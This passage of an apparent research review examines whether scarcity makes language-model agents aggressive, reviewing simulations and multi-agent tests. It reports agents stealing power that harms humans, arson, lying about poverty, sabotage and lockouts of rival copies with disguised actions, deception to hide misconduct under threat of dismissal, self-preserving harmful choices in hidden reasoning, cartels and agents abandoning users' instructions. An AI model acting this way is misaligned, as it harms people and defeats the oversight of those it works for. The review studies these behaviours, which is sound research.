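| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83.3 | 33.3 |

Masumori and Ikegami do not give the number of trials, but the spread of the results supports the estimate of six trials per model in each version. For example, GPT-4.1-mini shared in 16.7% of "game" trials, with an average of 2.83 acts of sharing per trial and a standard deviation of 6.94. One trial with 17 acts of sharing and five with none would produce these numbers.

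GPT-4o therefore attacked in five of six trials, and in one of six when told it was in a game. If the extra sentence had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time. The same calculation gives about 1.5% for the gap between GPT-4o and a model that never attacked, but this overstates the evidence because GPT-4o was picked as the most aggressive of eight models. Both Gemini models attacked in three of six trials, which is not clearly different from none. Masumori and Ikegami's discussion also swaps the two results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so that row is less certain.

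Some of the attacks may have been retaliation. One agent explained its decision by citing both its low energy and an earlier attack by the other agent.

The poison test gives a reason to doubt that the models have a single survival instinct, because avoiding death and killing to stay alive seem to be separate tendencies. GPT-4.1-mini always obeyed the order when the path was safe but usually refused to cross the poison, so it seemed reluctant to die. Yet it never attacked for energy. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the poison every time but attacked in half the trials.

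### Scarcity and harm to humans

Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, compared three levels of supply across 11 models, whereas the two-agent test had only one level. Four agents running on the same model each needed 12.5 units of power to survive 13 turns. They could draw on a shared battery, give power to each other, or take 10 units at a time from a grid that supplied hospitals and homes. The researchers told each agent that survival was its primary goal, but also that using the grid was forbidden and directly harmed humans.

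In the scarce condition, each agent began with 10 units and the battery held another 10, so all four agents could survive if each drew 2.5. Each agent and the battery began with 15 units in the moderate condition and 30 in the abundant condition, so agents in these two conditions already had enough to survive. Taking from the grid counts as expansionist aggression here because the agent gains new power by depriving other people of it.

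The table shows how many times the four agents together took from the grid, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Abundant | Moderate | Scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.9 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.9 | 5.9 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.2 | 9.6 | 13.8 |
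| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B | 18.0 | 23.2 | 21.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 27.6 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 34.3 | 36.0 |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 30.8 | 34.2 |

Averaged over all the models, thefts rose from 11.2 in abundance to 14.4 in scarcity, a modest rise compared with the differences between models. The choice of model accounts for about 96% of the variation among the 33 averages in the table, and the level of supply for about 1%. The rest reflects models responding differently to the same change in supply. In Mohammadi and Yavari's tests, about 84% of pairs of models differed significantly at the same level of supply, while only five of the 11 models changed significantly as supply changed.

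These percentages depend on the models and conditions the researchers chose. A harsher shortage might have had a larger effect, and a less varied group of models would have differed less. But agents caused harm even without a shortage. In the abundant condition, agents running on o4-mini began with more than twice the power they needed and still took from the grid about 27 times per run.

Some agents misjudged what they needed. In a run with moderate supply, an agent running on Gemini 2.0 Flash described 16 units as "dangerously low" on turn 5, although its reserves were adequate and at most nine turns remained. To predict such an agent's behaviour from its resources, we would have to know how it interprets them as well as how much it has.

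Agents running on the most restrained models often died in the scarce condition. Only 45% of those running on Claude 3.5 Haiku and 40% of those running on Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B survived. They could all have lived without harming anyone by dividing the battery equally.

### Who goes short when jobs disappear

In Mohammadi and Yavari's experiment, the agents in each run all used the same model and began with equal power. The Energy Society mixed five models, and some ran low on energy much faster than others. Agents used 0.015 × √size units of energy for each token (a word or part of a word) they generated, so 1,000 tokens took 30 units for a model of size 4 and 45 for one of size 9. They gained energy by answering test questions, worth 200, 500 or 800 units depending on difficulty, and successful agents that chose the same question split the reward.

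When the agents competed, halving the number of jobs did not shut down any of the three small models. Of the larger models, Qwen3-8B lasted an average of 14.0 of the 30 rounds with 12 jobs per round and 9.2 with 6. Qwen3.5-9B lasted slightly longer with fewer jobs, averaging 5.2 rounds with 12 jobs and 7.2 with 6. Each condition had only five runs, and results varied widely between runs, so neither change is firm evidence of how scarcity affects larger models.

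How the researchers charged for tokens helped determine which agents ran short of resources. When they charged every model the same amount per token, all five stayed active to the end, although the larger models still used more tokens. An agent's resources in this simulation are therefore hard to separate from the model it runs on. If the poorer agents had been more aggressive, both scarcity and the typical behavior of larger models would have been possible explanations.

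Direct aggression was rare. In one version, an agent could spend 10 units to sabotage a job so that nobody earned anything from it. Only Qwen3-8B did this, four times in all. It was one of the models that tended to run out of energy, but four cases are too few to show that need was the reason. Sabotage also took an agent's whole turn, so the agent gave up the chance to earn up to 800 units. The researchers tested sabotage with the usual 12 jobs, so we do not know whether scarcity would have made it more common.

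Competing agents also recommended the same job to several other agents more often than cooperating agents did. If those agents had followed the advice, they would have had to split the reward. This might have been sabotage or bad planning, but in either case it would not appear in a record of attacks.

### Richer and poorer neighbours

Moroni, Prefumo and colleagues provide more direct evidence on resource position in *Emergent Kin-Based Behavior in LLM Artificial Societies*. They placed 50 agents running on GPT-4o-mini in another version of Sugarscape, with six average supply levels from 0.5 to 3 units of sugar per square. They ran each tested combination of supply and grid size ten times.

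Every agent had a "gene", a number between −1 and 1 that its offspring inherited with a small change. According to the instructions, the more two agents' genes differed, the more likely they were to attack each other. The loser of a fight died, and the winner took all its sugar. The agent with more sugar almost always won, but the researchers did not tell the agents this or let them see how much sugar their neighbours had.

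As sugar became more plentiful, attacks fell from about 4–5% of decisions to 2–3%. This supports the prediction that scarcity raises aggression, although attacks were uncommon at every level of supply. Differences between genes explained less than 0.1% of the variation in attacks, so the suggestion that agents should be hostile to strangers had little effect.

The researchers also compared the sugar reserves of adjacent agents.

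| Agent's reserves compared with its neighbour's | Attacks per opportunity |
|---|---|
| More than 100 units richer | 2.6% |
| 5 to 10 units poorer | 0.8% |
| More than 100 units poorer | 1.5% |

Agents attacked most often when they were much richer and least often when they were slightly poorer, which gives some support to both the need-based and strength-based predictions. Moroni and colleagues suggest that rich agents could somehow estimate their advantage, while much poorer agents attacked out of desperation.

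That explanation is hard to confirm, because the agents knew their own sugar reserves but not their neighbours'. An agent could also be 100 units poorer than a very rich neighbour without being close to starvation. Age also complicates the comparison. Agents that had survived for more than 75 steps had usually built up large reserves, yet they attacked in only about 2% of decisions, compared with 5–6% for the youngest. Randomly giving different reserves to agents of the same age would show whether the reserves themselves affect how often agents attack.

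### When living becomes more expensive

An experimenter can also create scarcity by raising how much food each agent needs. Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, did this with 16 agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Food grew back at the same rate in every run, but the amount each agent used per turn varied.

| Food used per turn | Attacks | Trades | Turns played |
|---|---|---|---|
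| 2 (first run) | 76 | 11 | 60 |
| 2 (second run) | 85 | 12 | 60 |
| 4 | 63 | 12 | 60 |
| 5 | 61 | 29 | 60 |
| 6 | 39 | 16 | 58 |
| 7 | 19 | 8 | 20 |

The number of attacks and the number of surviving agents both fell as the level of need rose. Attacks made up roughly 12% of all actions at the lowest level of need and 9% at the highest. Scarcity therefore had little effect on the rate of aggression in these runs and mainly shortened the game. The peak in trading at 5 units is uncertain because it comes from a single run.

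Claude 3.5 Sonnet attacked often here, whereas the two other Claude models in Masumori and Ikegami's test never did. Both the models and the simulated worlds differed, so we can't say which difference mattered, but we can't assume that one Claude model will be peaceful because another was.

Pasichnyk also ran one game in which agents could reproduce if a partner agreed. Each agent used 2 units of food per turn, as in the runs with 76 and 85 attacks, but none attacked. Killing another agent under these rules could remove a possible partner, whereas under a population cap it would open a place for offspring. A need for partners may therefore discourage aggression even though it limits reproduction. But Pasichnyk also used a smaller grid, divided the agents into two roles and let them send messages, so we can't tell from one game which change stopped the attacks.

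### Newer models in a shrinking fishery

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Five agents shared a fishery for up to 12 rounds. Each agent needed 7 units of fish per round, so the group needed 35. The fishery could sustain a catch of 50 in the abundant version, but this fell over time to 32.5 and 28 in the two scarcer versions. Agents proposed laws, written as short computer programs, and voted on them. A law could permanently expel a member, which counts as aggression here because it removes another agent.

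The agents often proposed expulsion but rarely approved it. About 17% of proposals would have expelled someone named on the ballot, and only 1.6% of those passed.

Rehm then held separate votes on a fixed law, changing only the state of the fishery and what the voters read. Agents accepted their own removal 4% of the time when fish were plentiful, 8% in the middle version and 34% when the fishery could not feed everyone. In the harshest version, a note about their duty to the community raised acceptance to 91%, while a note telling them to act in their own interest lowered it to 2.5%. When fish were plentiful, these notes changed acceptance by less than 9 percentage points.

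Scarcity also made agents more willing to approve a law that would remove someone later without naming them on the ballot. With plentiful fish, such a law received 22.6 percentage points less support than a similar law that harmed nobody. The gap shrank to 5.2 points in the middle version and disappeared in the harshest. Most voters described the removal in their own words when explaining their votes, so misunderstanding explains little of this. Across all three versions, agents approved the immediate removal of a named victim 8.3% of the time and the later removal of an unnamed one 54.7% of the time.

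Reserves also had a large effect. When Rehm gave the group a shared stock of 100 units in the harshest version, proposals to expel members almost disappeared, and all five agents survived in 10 of 40 runs. The fishery was equally poor with and without the stock, so this is good evidence that shared reserves can reduce attempts to remove others. The result doesn't show whether a rich member would treat a poor one differently, because the stock belonged to everyone.

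### A learned tendency or a familiar story?

Masumori and Ikegami argue that human writing is full of reasoning about survival and that models learn it in training. A sceptic might reply that the models are role-playing. Stories about two starving survivors with one way to get food are common, and a model trained to continue text may be writing the next scene. One agent in Masumori and Ikegami's test said, "I am forced to attack due to my low energy," and added that there were no hard feelings, which could be dialogue from such a story.

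Both explanations trace the behaviour to text, but they lead to different predictions. A learned tendency should respond to the agent's actual reserves and persist when the experimenter describes the same situation differently. Behaviour that comes from playing a role should change with the story, even if the numbers stay the same.

Several results favour the role-play explanation. In the basic version of the Energy Society, no agent donated energy when told to maximise its own total. When told to maximise the group's total, one agent spent 29% of its turns donating. Mohammadi and Yavari added messages about guilt after an agent took from the grid and about satisfaction after it cooperated. In the scarce condition, thefts per run fell from 36.0 to 8.2 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 31.3 to 6.9 for Qwen 2.5 72B. For both models, the messages changed behaviour more than twice as much as moving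 from abundance to scarcity did. Rehm's notes on duty and self-interest had a similarly large effect.

GPT-4o attacked less in the "game" version, where it was told that the situation was only a game. Masumori and Ikegami take this as a sign that its earlier attacks reflected a real survival instinct, but the added sentence also changed the story, so role-play would explain the result equally well. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials in both versions, which fits a stable tendency better, although six trials are too few to rule out a moderate change.

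Other evidence points to learned tendencies. Replacing "attack and kill" with milder wording made little difference in Masumori and Ikegami's preliminary tests. Moroni and colleagues' suggestion that different genes should make agents hostile had little effect on GPT-4o-mini, which is surprising if the model was simply following its instructions. Mohammadi and Yavari gave every model the same story, so the large differences between models must come from the models themselves.

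Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Survive at All Costs*, looked for the source of such differences inside the models. They tested 20 models on 1,000 written scenarios in which an AI system could accept a threat to its existence or protect itself by causing harm. The scenarios tested responses to threat rather than to scarcity. Harmful choices were associated with a pattern of internal activity linked to self-preservation, and adjusting this pattern changed the choices.

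This is evidence that something in the model contributes to the behaviour, but a model role-playing a desperate character may produce the same pattern. The test also invited a dramatic answer, because Lu and colleagues asked each model for one thought to show users and another to keep hidden. GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful option in 0.9% of its public thoughts and 92.7% of its hidden ones. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never chose it in its hidden thoughts, but it refused to answer 68% of the time.

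The most likely explanation is that models have learned different tendencies and that the wording of a situation strongly affects which ones appear. To separate the two influences, researchers could describe energy as an ordinary account balance, omit words such as "die" and "survive", and assign balances at random. If agents with low balances still took more from others, a survival story could not explain the behavior.

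## Conflict in shared towns, computers and networks

Agents in the small survival simulations had a few actions and one obvious way to take from a neighbour. Agents in real use have far more options, run for longer and share machines with other agents whose instructions they have never seen. Researchers have begun to study such settings, but many conditions vary at once, so it is harder to trace an attack to any one of them.

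### Five towns with the same rules

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town where ten language-model agents live for 15 days. The town has more than 40 places, and the agents have over 120 tools, including tools for blogging, voting, punching, stealing and setting buildings on fire.

An agent constantly loses energy and dies when its energy runs out. To recharge, it has to go home and spend credits, the town's currency. Each agent starts with 3 credits and earns more by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. It can also receive credits as gifts or steal up to 10 at a time. Arson closes a building for four hours, so burning a rival's home stops the rival from recharging there during that time but gives the arsonist no energy.

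The researchers ran five towns with the same starting resources, roles and rules. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth used a mixture of all four models. The crime counts below cover completed punches, thefts and acts of arson. They come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the first report by Emergence AI, the company behind the platform.

| Model | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | How long the town lasted |
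|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | Full run |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | Full run |
| Mixture of the four | 352 | 3 | Full run |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | About 4 days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | Up to 7 days |

The Gemini and Grok towns both had about 46 crimes a day. The Gemini town's total was almost four times as high because the Grok agents died sooner. Every town began with the same supply, so we cannot attribute the differences between them to scarcity.

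The GPT-5-mini town does not fit well with the prediction that agents in need attack. All ten agents ran out of energy and each had a tool for stealing credits, but together they committed only two crimes. Emergence AI reports that the agents failed to take the actions that would have kept them alive, so they probably had little reason to steal because they were making little effort to survive, rather than because they were showing restraint. Low reserves were not enough to make these agents aggressive, but agents that tried harder to survive might have responded differently.

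The numbers in the table come from one run per town. The company ran each configuration "several times" and reports that the overall pattern held, but it doesn't give the number of runs or the range of results. The two reports also differ on the mixed town, where Akkil and colleagues break down 237 violations instead of 352. Neither report draws causal conclusions about the models.

Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* (September 2026) reports the makers' explanation that the agents had enough time to develop distinct traits. This explanation cannot be complete, because the Grok agents began fighting within hours, and five of the ten had broken the rules by the end of the first day.

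### Instructions, neighbours and false poverty

The instructions may have raised the level of violence in every town. They said that violence was criminal, but listed punching and intimidation among the ways to gain influence, one of four needs that agents had to keep up. They also told the "conflict mediator" agent to create conflict, through physical confrontation if necessary.

In *The PIMMUR Principles*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) audited 42 studies of language-model societies and found that 65.3% of prompts steered agents too strongly towards a particular outcome. When they repeated five experiments under stricter rules, the reported effects often vanished or reversed. They also asked five models to guess each study's purpose from its instructions. All five recognised Masumori and Ikegami's Sugarscape experiment, which strengthens the suspicion that some of its agents were acting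 out a familiar scenario.

Emergence World is newer than the audit. Its long list of tools probably helps to hide what the researchers are measuring, but its instructions offer violence as a way to meet a need, which falls short of Zhou and colleagues' standard of minimal control. Still, the Claude agents received the same instructions and committed no crimes, so the wording alone cannot explain the differences between towns.

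Akkil and colleagues argue that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the society around it. Rule-breaking made up 4.6% of the Grok agents' actions in their own town but only 0.4% in the mixed one. However, the mixed town had only three Grok agents, who filled three of the ten roles, so the comparison changes the roles as well as the neighbours.

Agents running on the same model also differed widely in how many violations they committed. In the mixed town, the Gemini agents Flora and Mira committed 114 and 102 of the 237 violations, while the third Gemini agent, the conflict mediator, committed three. All three had the same model and neighbours, so neither explains the gap. Differences in their credit reserves might, but the researchers did not compare each agent's violence with the credits it held.

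One case suggests retaliation. Kade, an agent running on Claude, broke no rules in 1,826 actions in the all-Claude town. In the mixed town, Flora burned Kade's home twice and the library twice. Kade then threatened Flora and stole from it twice, its only violations in 4,122 actions. The thefts followed an attack, so retaliation explains them at least as well as need does, though they look expansionist because Flora's credits would not undo the fires.

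Even in the town without crimes, agents took from others by deceit. Akkil and colleagues checked agents' statements against the town's ledger and confirmed 32 false claims of poverty, in which an agent with credits said it had none and asked for some. Eighteen came from the Claude town. The researchers counted each message separately, so these may belong to only a few episodes. If a neighbour believes such a claim and pays, it loses credits, which makes the lie aggressive in the sense used here. Because agents sometimes lie about their reserves, researchers cannot rely on an agent's own account of them when studying whether poor agents attack more.

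### Three copies with incompatible orders

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which agents fought without any shortage of energy or threat of death. The company based the test on behaviour it had seen in real use. Three copies of one Claude model each had their own computer and shared a fourth, which held a Python program. Anthropic told each copy to rewrite the program in a different language, and did not tell it that the others existed. The copies worked for four hours in each episode, and the company ran 120 episodes for each of several models.

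Copies of every model soon concluded that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They protected their own versions of the program and sabotaged the other copies' versions. In many episodes, one copy locked its rivals out of the shared machine. Some also disguised their actions or made them look like another copy's work.

None of the copies stood to gain energy or extra life by doing this. They were competing for control of one program, which could not be written in three languages at once. A faster machine with more memory would not have helped, and a second machine would not have satisfied orders to convert the program on the first. The situation is more like a full population than a famine. The copies also did not fight because one had fewer resources, since all three ran on the same model and had their own computers.

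Misreading the situation made the conflict worse. A copy that finds its work undone has reason to ask about it if it thinks a colleague has different orders, but reason to lock the other copy out if it thinks it is under attack. The locked-out copy then sees apparent proof of hostility. Jervis described the same spiral among states that try to make themselves safer. Fear of losing their own work, more than greed for each other's, would be enough to keep the copies in conflict.

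It also becomes hard to tell which copies are defending and which are expanding. A copy defends when it guards the version it has installed and expands when it replaces another copy's version. The two copies switch roles after each replacement, so a tally of four hours' fighting could show every copy doing both.

### How the copies stopped fighting

Anthropic sorted the episodes by whether they ended by force (one copy locked out the rest), by passivity (all but one gave up), in a truce, or without settling. Copies of Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of episodes, or about 118 of 120. For two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or did not settle. With 120 episodes per model, a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

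The truces came when copies realised that the others were following conflicting orders. Many then removed their harmful code, left written apologies and asked for a human to decide. Anthropic did not test a remedy separately, so we do not know whether this realisation caused the truces or whether the copies that reached it were more inclined to make peace anyway. Anthropic could find out by telling the copies about each other's orders at the start of a random half of the episodes.

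Greater ability did not by itself make the copies peaceful. Copies running on the Mythos models often locked out their rivals first, and in some episodes later reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. A truce could also leave users without what they had asked for. In several episodes, Mythos 5 copies held a contest for the best-performing version of the program. The copy working in the language Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but favoured Rust, and the losers then abandoned their users' instructions.

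Competition did not always lead to conflict in Anthropic's tests. In a pricing game, three to eight agents sold goods, each trying to maximise its own profit. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they could talk privately, and still matched each other's prices through a public list when they could not. All the sellers could gain from this, at their customers' expense. The copies rewriting the program could not make a deal that benefited them all, because any choice of language left at least two instructions unfulfilled.

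### Too many requests for one resource

Shared systems can also fail through overload. In another of Anthropic's tests, agents managed queues of jobs on a system with limited bandwidth. When they had no way to coordinate, they flooded it with up to 30 requests a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests and only 117 accepted jobs.

Johnson studied overload in a more controlled setting. In each round, seven agents running on small language models each decided whether to try to use a resource that had room for one to six of them. If there was room for everyone who tried, those agents each gained a point and the others each lost one. If too many tried, the scores were reversed.

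Each agent's model read how many agents had tried in recent rounds and forecast the next number. A program outside the agent used the forecast to calculate *q*, the probability that there would be room. The agent then tried with probability

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*),

where *p* is the agent's disposition. An agent with *p* = 1 follows the forecast and one with *p* = 0 does the opposite. If *q* is 0.8, the first tries 80% of the time and the second 20%. Agents that could learn adjusted *p* over the 500 rounds.

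When there was room for fewer than four agents, the least overload came from identical agents that could not learn and tried at random, independently of one another. Identical agents that could learn produced the most overload, because they could drift into all trying at once. Learning agents with varied models produced less overload than the identical learners but more than the random agents.

The comparison gives the simplest agents an advantage because Johnson set their probability of trying to the capacity divided by the number of agents, so average demand always matched supply. With room for two of the seven agents, each tries with probability 2/7, and the system overloads in about 32% of rounds. Agents that did not know the capacity could not have chosen this probability. In the other populations, the capacity entered only through the calculation of *q*.

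Johnson then let varied, learning agents form groups with others of similar disposition. They usually split into two opposing groups of three, with one agent left over. Members of a group tend to act together, so smaller groups limit how far demand can swing. Johnson measured the possible swing by adding the squares of the group sizes, which gives 3² + 3² + 1² = 19, compared with 7² = 49 for a single group of seven. When there was room for two agents, forming groups reduced overload by 11.9 percentage points. This comparison is more reliable because Johnson used the same random seeds with and without groups. But the groups followed a rule that Johnson wrote, and it remains unclear whether agents would form them without it.

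The ranking reversed when capacity was ample. Varied agents that could learn almost never overloaded the system once there was room for more than about 60% of them. The simplest agents raised their demand to match the larger supply, and would still overload it in about 36% of rounds when there was room for five. Groups now did slightly more harm than good. In a larger test with 15 agents and room for ten, groups increased overload by 8.9 points.

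Overloading the system is different from aggression, and here, when one more agent's attempt to use the resource overloads it, every agent that held back gains a point. Johnson likens the groups to the tribes in *Lord of the Flies* because some of their members prospered while the system failed. When the resource had room for only one agent, the system overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, yet agents inclined to follow their forecasts won 84.2% of the time. Since an agent wins an overloaded round by staying away, these agents must have won at least three-quarters of all rounds by leaving the resource alone rather than by taking it from others.

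Overload might lead to attacks if agents could shut each other out, as the copies on Anthropic's shared machine did. Johnson's agents could not do this, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether they would have.

### From incidents to causes

Anthropic's test shows that agents can fight even when supplies are not short, and the GPT-5-mini town shows that starving agents do not always attack. Neither measures how much scarcity adds to conflict. To measure that, researchers would have to run the same model many times in towns that differed only in supply, for example in how fast energy falls. Akkil and colleagues' platform can stage a sudden shortage, but their five-town study varied the models instead.

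An easier check is already possible because the town's ledger records every transfer, theft and reward. Researchers could compare each thief's balance just before a theft with the balances of agents that had the same opportunity but did not steal. Nobody assigned those balances at random, so a link between poverty and theft might only mean that agents that earn poorly also steal readily.

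## What follows for the conditions of deployment

Whoever deploys an agent decides how much it can spend, how long it runs, what it shares with other agents, whether it can start copies of itself and whether it keeps anything it earns. Each choice affects the agent's resources and so might make attacks more or less worthwhile. Engineers have tried a few remedies on working agents. Most other advice is extrapolated from theorems, animal studies or simulated grid worlds, and may not apply to deployed agents.

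### When a larger penalty changes nothing

The assistant in the survival bandit gambles when its budget is low and few rounds remain, and a larger penalty cannot stop it because its losses are capped. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that changing the rewards can still rule out a bad outcome if the agent has a safe action that shares no possible outcomes with the dangerous one. The designer then rewards an outcome that only the safe action can produce. In the bandit, asking for more detail always leaves the user neutral, and no other reply ever does. With a budget of 10 and one round left, asking is worth 1 point and the very detailed answer 9, so a bonus of more than 8 for a neutral user makes asking the best choice. A bonus for a satisfied user would not work, because the very detailed answer satisfies the user 95% of the time and would earn most of the bonus.

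The bonus does harm if the designer applies it at every budget level. An assistant with plenty of budget should give the moderate answer, worth 7 points, but the bonus would make asking a question worth more than 9. The assistant would keep asking questions and never answer, so the designer should apply the bonus only when the budget is low.

A larger budget also reduces aggression. With one round left, the assistant switches to the moderate answer once its budget exceeds 50, because it then has enough to lose for the penalty to matter. But a larger budget has a drawback when there are rivals. In De Courson and Nettle's model, very rich agents exploited others when exploitation brought a net gain on average, because they could withstand the punishment. A larger budget should therefore reduce aggression only where aggression brings a net loss on average.

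These remedies rest on proofs, since the researchers' trials with language models tested whether the gamble appears but not whether the remedies stop it. The proofs assume an agent that maximises its expected reward, and newer models come closer to this than older ones did. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens in a game and a guaranteed amount between 5 and 15. GPT-4.1 treated a sure 7.57 tokens as equal to the gamble, which is risk-averse. GPT-5.6's figure was 9.49, which Mikaelson and colleagues count as risk-neutral. Claude Opus 5 was an exception because it was more risk-averse, and Opus 5.5 was so cautious that it often refused. They warn that choices between lotteries may not predict what a model does as an agent.

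### Longer horizons and the end of the context window

A longer horizon makes an agent cautious again because it loses more by stopping early. With a budget of 10, asking for more detail earns the assistant 8 fewer points now but raises its chance of continuing from 95% to 100%. Asking is better once the rest of the conversation is worth more than 160 points, since 5% of 160 is 8. At 7 points a round, that is about 23 more rounds.

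Jarne Ornia and colleagues estimate that the number of extra rounds needed rises with the value of the agent's future and falls as the safer action's survival advantage grows. In one of their examples, the agent gave up the risky action between 100 and 200 rounds. A designer cannot always extend the horizon that far, because planning further ahead takes more computation.

Extending the agents' time horizon may also backfire when they share resources, since patient agents in Gathering usually fired more often. A setting that makes an agent careful on its own may not keep it peaceful around others.

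Language-model agents are also limited by the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks too early as it neared this limit, a behavior sometimes called "context anxiety". The company's engineers added resets to the harness, the program that runs the model and carries out its actions. When they used the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, the behavior was gone and the resets were "dead weight".

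This evidence comes from working agents, although Anthropic gives no rates. The approaching context limit made Sonnet 4.5 give up early, but did not make it take anything from others. The problem disappeared when the model changed, so a deployer who has adjusted an agent's limits should test them again after each upgrade. Anthropic now also stores a full record of events outside the context window. The agent can look up earlier steps there, so it loses less of what it needs when the window fills.

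### Businesses under pressure

If low reserves make agents aggressive, simulated businesses should behave worse as they approach bankruptcy. Competition for income alone does not always cause misconduct. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), agents running rival coffee roasters tried to maximise their net income but never traded with or messaged their rivals, so they did not collude.

Lu and colleagues added a threat by telling four models, each acting as a company's financial manager, that repeated losses would lead to dismissal. In each of five runs per model, the company made profits for two years and then losses for three. All four models reported the profitable years correctly, so they could do the task. From the models' behavior in the loss years, the researchers conclude that the models may deliberately deceive to hide misconduct. But dismissal threatened the agent's position, not its reserves,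 and the researchers also told the models that nobody might be watching.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) tested seller agents whose prompts put them under pressure from higher platform fees, a price war or a debt crisis. When buyers could rely only on the sellers' reputations, deception was about equally common under all three. Adding warranties cut the study's measure of deception to an average of 0.0 under fee pressure and 1.0 under debt, but it stayed at 8.0 in price wars.

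The result for debt is surprising if penalties fail to deter agents with nothing left. One explanation is that the prompts described a debt crisis without capping what a seller could lose. The price-war average varied widely between runs, so the difference between rivalry and debt is uncertain. Still, researchers have tried warranties as a remedy on language-model agents, and in this market the warranties also raised sellers' profits and buyers' welfare.

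In a vending machine simulation, a strong agent exploited weaker ones. The company Andon Labs had several agents run machines at the same location, and Futurism reports that Claude organised a price cartel, sent competitors to expensive suppliers and sold chocolate bars to desperate ones at a considerable markup. In another Andon Labs simulation, according to Vending Times (2026), Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, and broke 11 agreements, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi one.

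We cannot tell from Opus 5's final balance whether wealth made it less trustworthy or breaking agreements made it wealthy. To find out, an experimenter would have to assign starting cash at random. Until someone does, deployers have no good reason to watch only the agents that are close to bankruptcy.

### Locks and assigned shares

Deployers can let agents compete for a resource or decide in advance who uses it. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how sixteen agents at Anthropic wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The agents shared one codebase and had no manager. Their compiler was 100,000 lines long and could compile the Linux operating system.

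An agent claimed a task by writing a text file, called a lock, into a shared folder, and removed the lock after merging its work. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the version-control software accepted only one lock, and the other agent had to choose again. This rule resembles the respect for ownership that can evolve in animals, except that the software determines which agent came first, so a latecomer gains nothing by contesting the claim.

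Locks worked while the agents had hundreds of separate tests to fix. They stopped helping when the agents began to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because that was one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so sixteen agents achieved no more than one would have, and more computing power would not have helped.

Carlini solved this by having GCC, an existing compiler, compile most of the files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler compile the rest. If the kernel then failed, the fault lay in the files the agents' compiler had handled. The agents could work in parallel again, each searching for different bugs in different files. The division was not perfect, because some pairs of files failed only in combination.

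Dividing the work likely caused the improvement, since the agents and their goal stayed the same. But this was one project without a comparison group, and its agents were all working on the same program. Locks are less reassuring when agents have conflicting orders. In Anthropic's test with three copies of Claude, shutting rivals out of the shared machine was a form of attack. An agent that can create a lock and never has to release it can keep others out indefinitely, much as it could by guarding the only entrance to a room.

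A permanent lock could also leave the excluded agents with little to lose by breaking it, like Grafen's desperados. Locks that expire would give them a reason to wait, as speckled wood butterflies can wait for another patch of sunlight. But an agent may then lose its claim halfway through a slow job. This advice is based on an analogy with animals, and the compiler project did not test it.

Assigned shares suit divisible resources, such as bandwidth or computing time. They would prevent the kind of flood that Anthropic saw in its test of job queues. However, fixed shares waste capacity when demand is uneven. If ten agents each have a tenth of a system and only three are busy, 70% of it is idle. Letting busy agents borrow unused shares recovers the capacity, but the owners then need a reliable way to get their shares back.

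### Who fills an empty place?

Copying software is easy, but running the copy takes computing power and money. Carlini's project ran nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000, or about $10 each. A program started a new session whenever an old one finished, so the agents did not decide how many to run.

Permissions also limit replication. Anthropic's service for running agents keeps access credentials out of the environment where an agent's own code runs, because an attacker who obtained them could start new sessions without restrictions. An agent in such a system cannot multiply just because it has spare energy, as the agents on Masumori and Ikegami's grid could. However, these descriptions of safeguards do not measure how often a capable agent could get around them.

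A cap on the number of agents limits crowding, but it can also give agents a reason to attack each other, since removing one opens a place for another. The strength of this incentive depends on who fills the place. An attacker that wants more copies of itself gains little if any of many survivors may fill it, and much more if the attacker can claim it first. The attacker gains nothing if the operator always restarts the victim's task.

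Based on the models of relative competition, operators should fill vacancies themselves and ignore which agent asks first. No simulation varied the population cap alone, so it is unclear whether caps provoke or prevent attacks in practice. Many deployed agents may not seek copies of themselves, in which case a cap only saves money.

Removing limits altogether carries a different danger. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that AI systems should have some rights, but not the right to reproduce. Raising a child takes years of effort, whereas AI copies could soon outnumber people by orders of magnitude. If the copies coordinated easily, they might also gain more by acting together against people than by trading with them.

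### Giving agents something to lose

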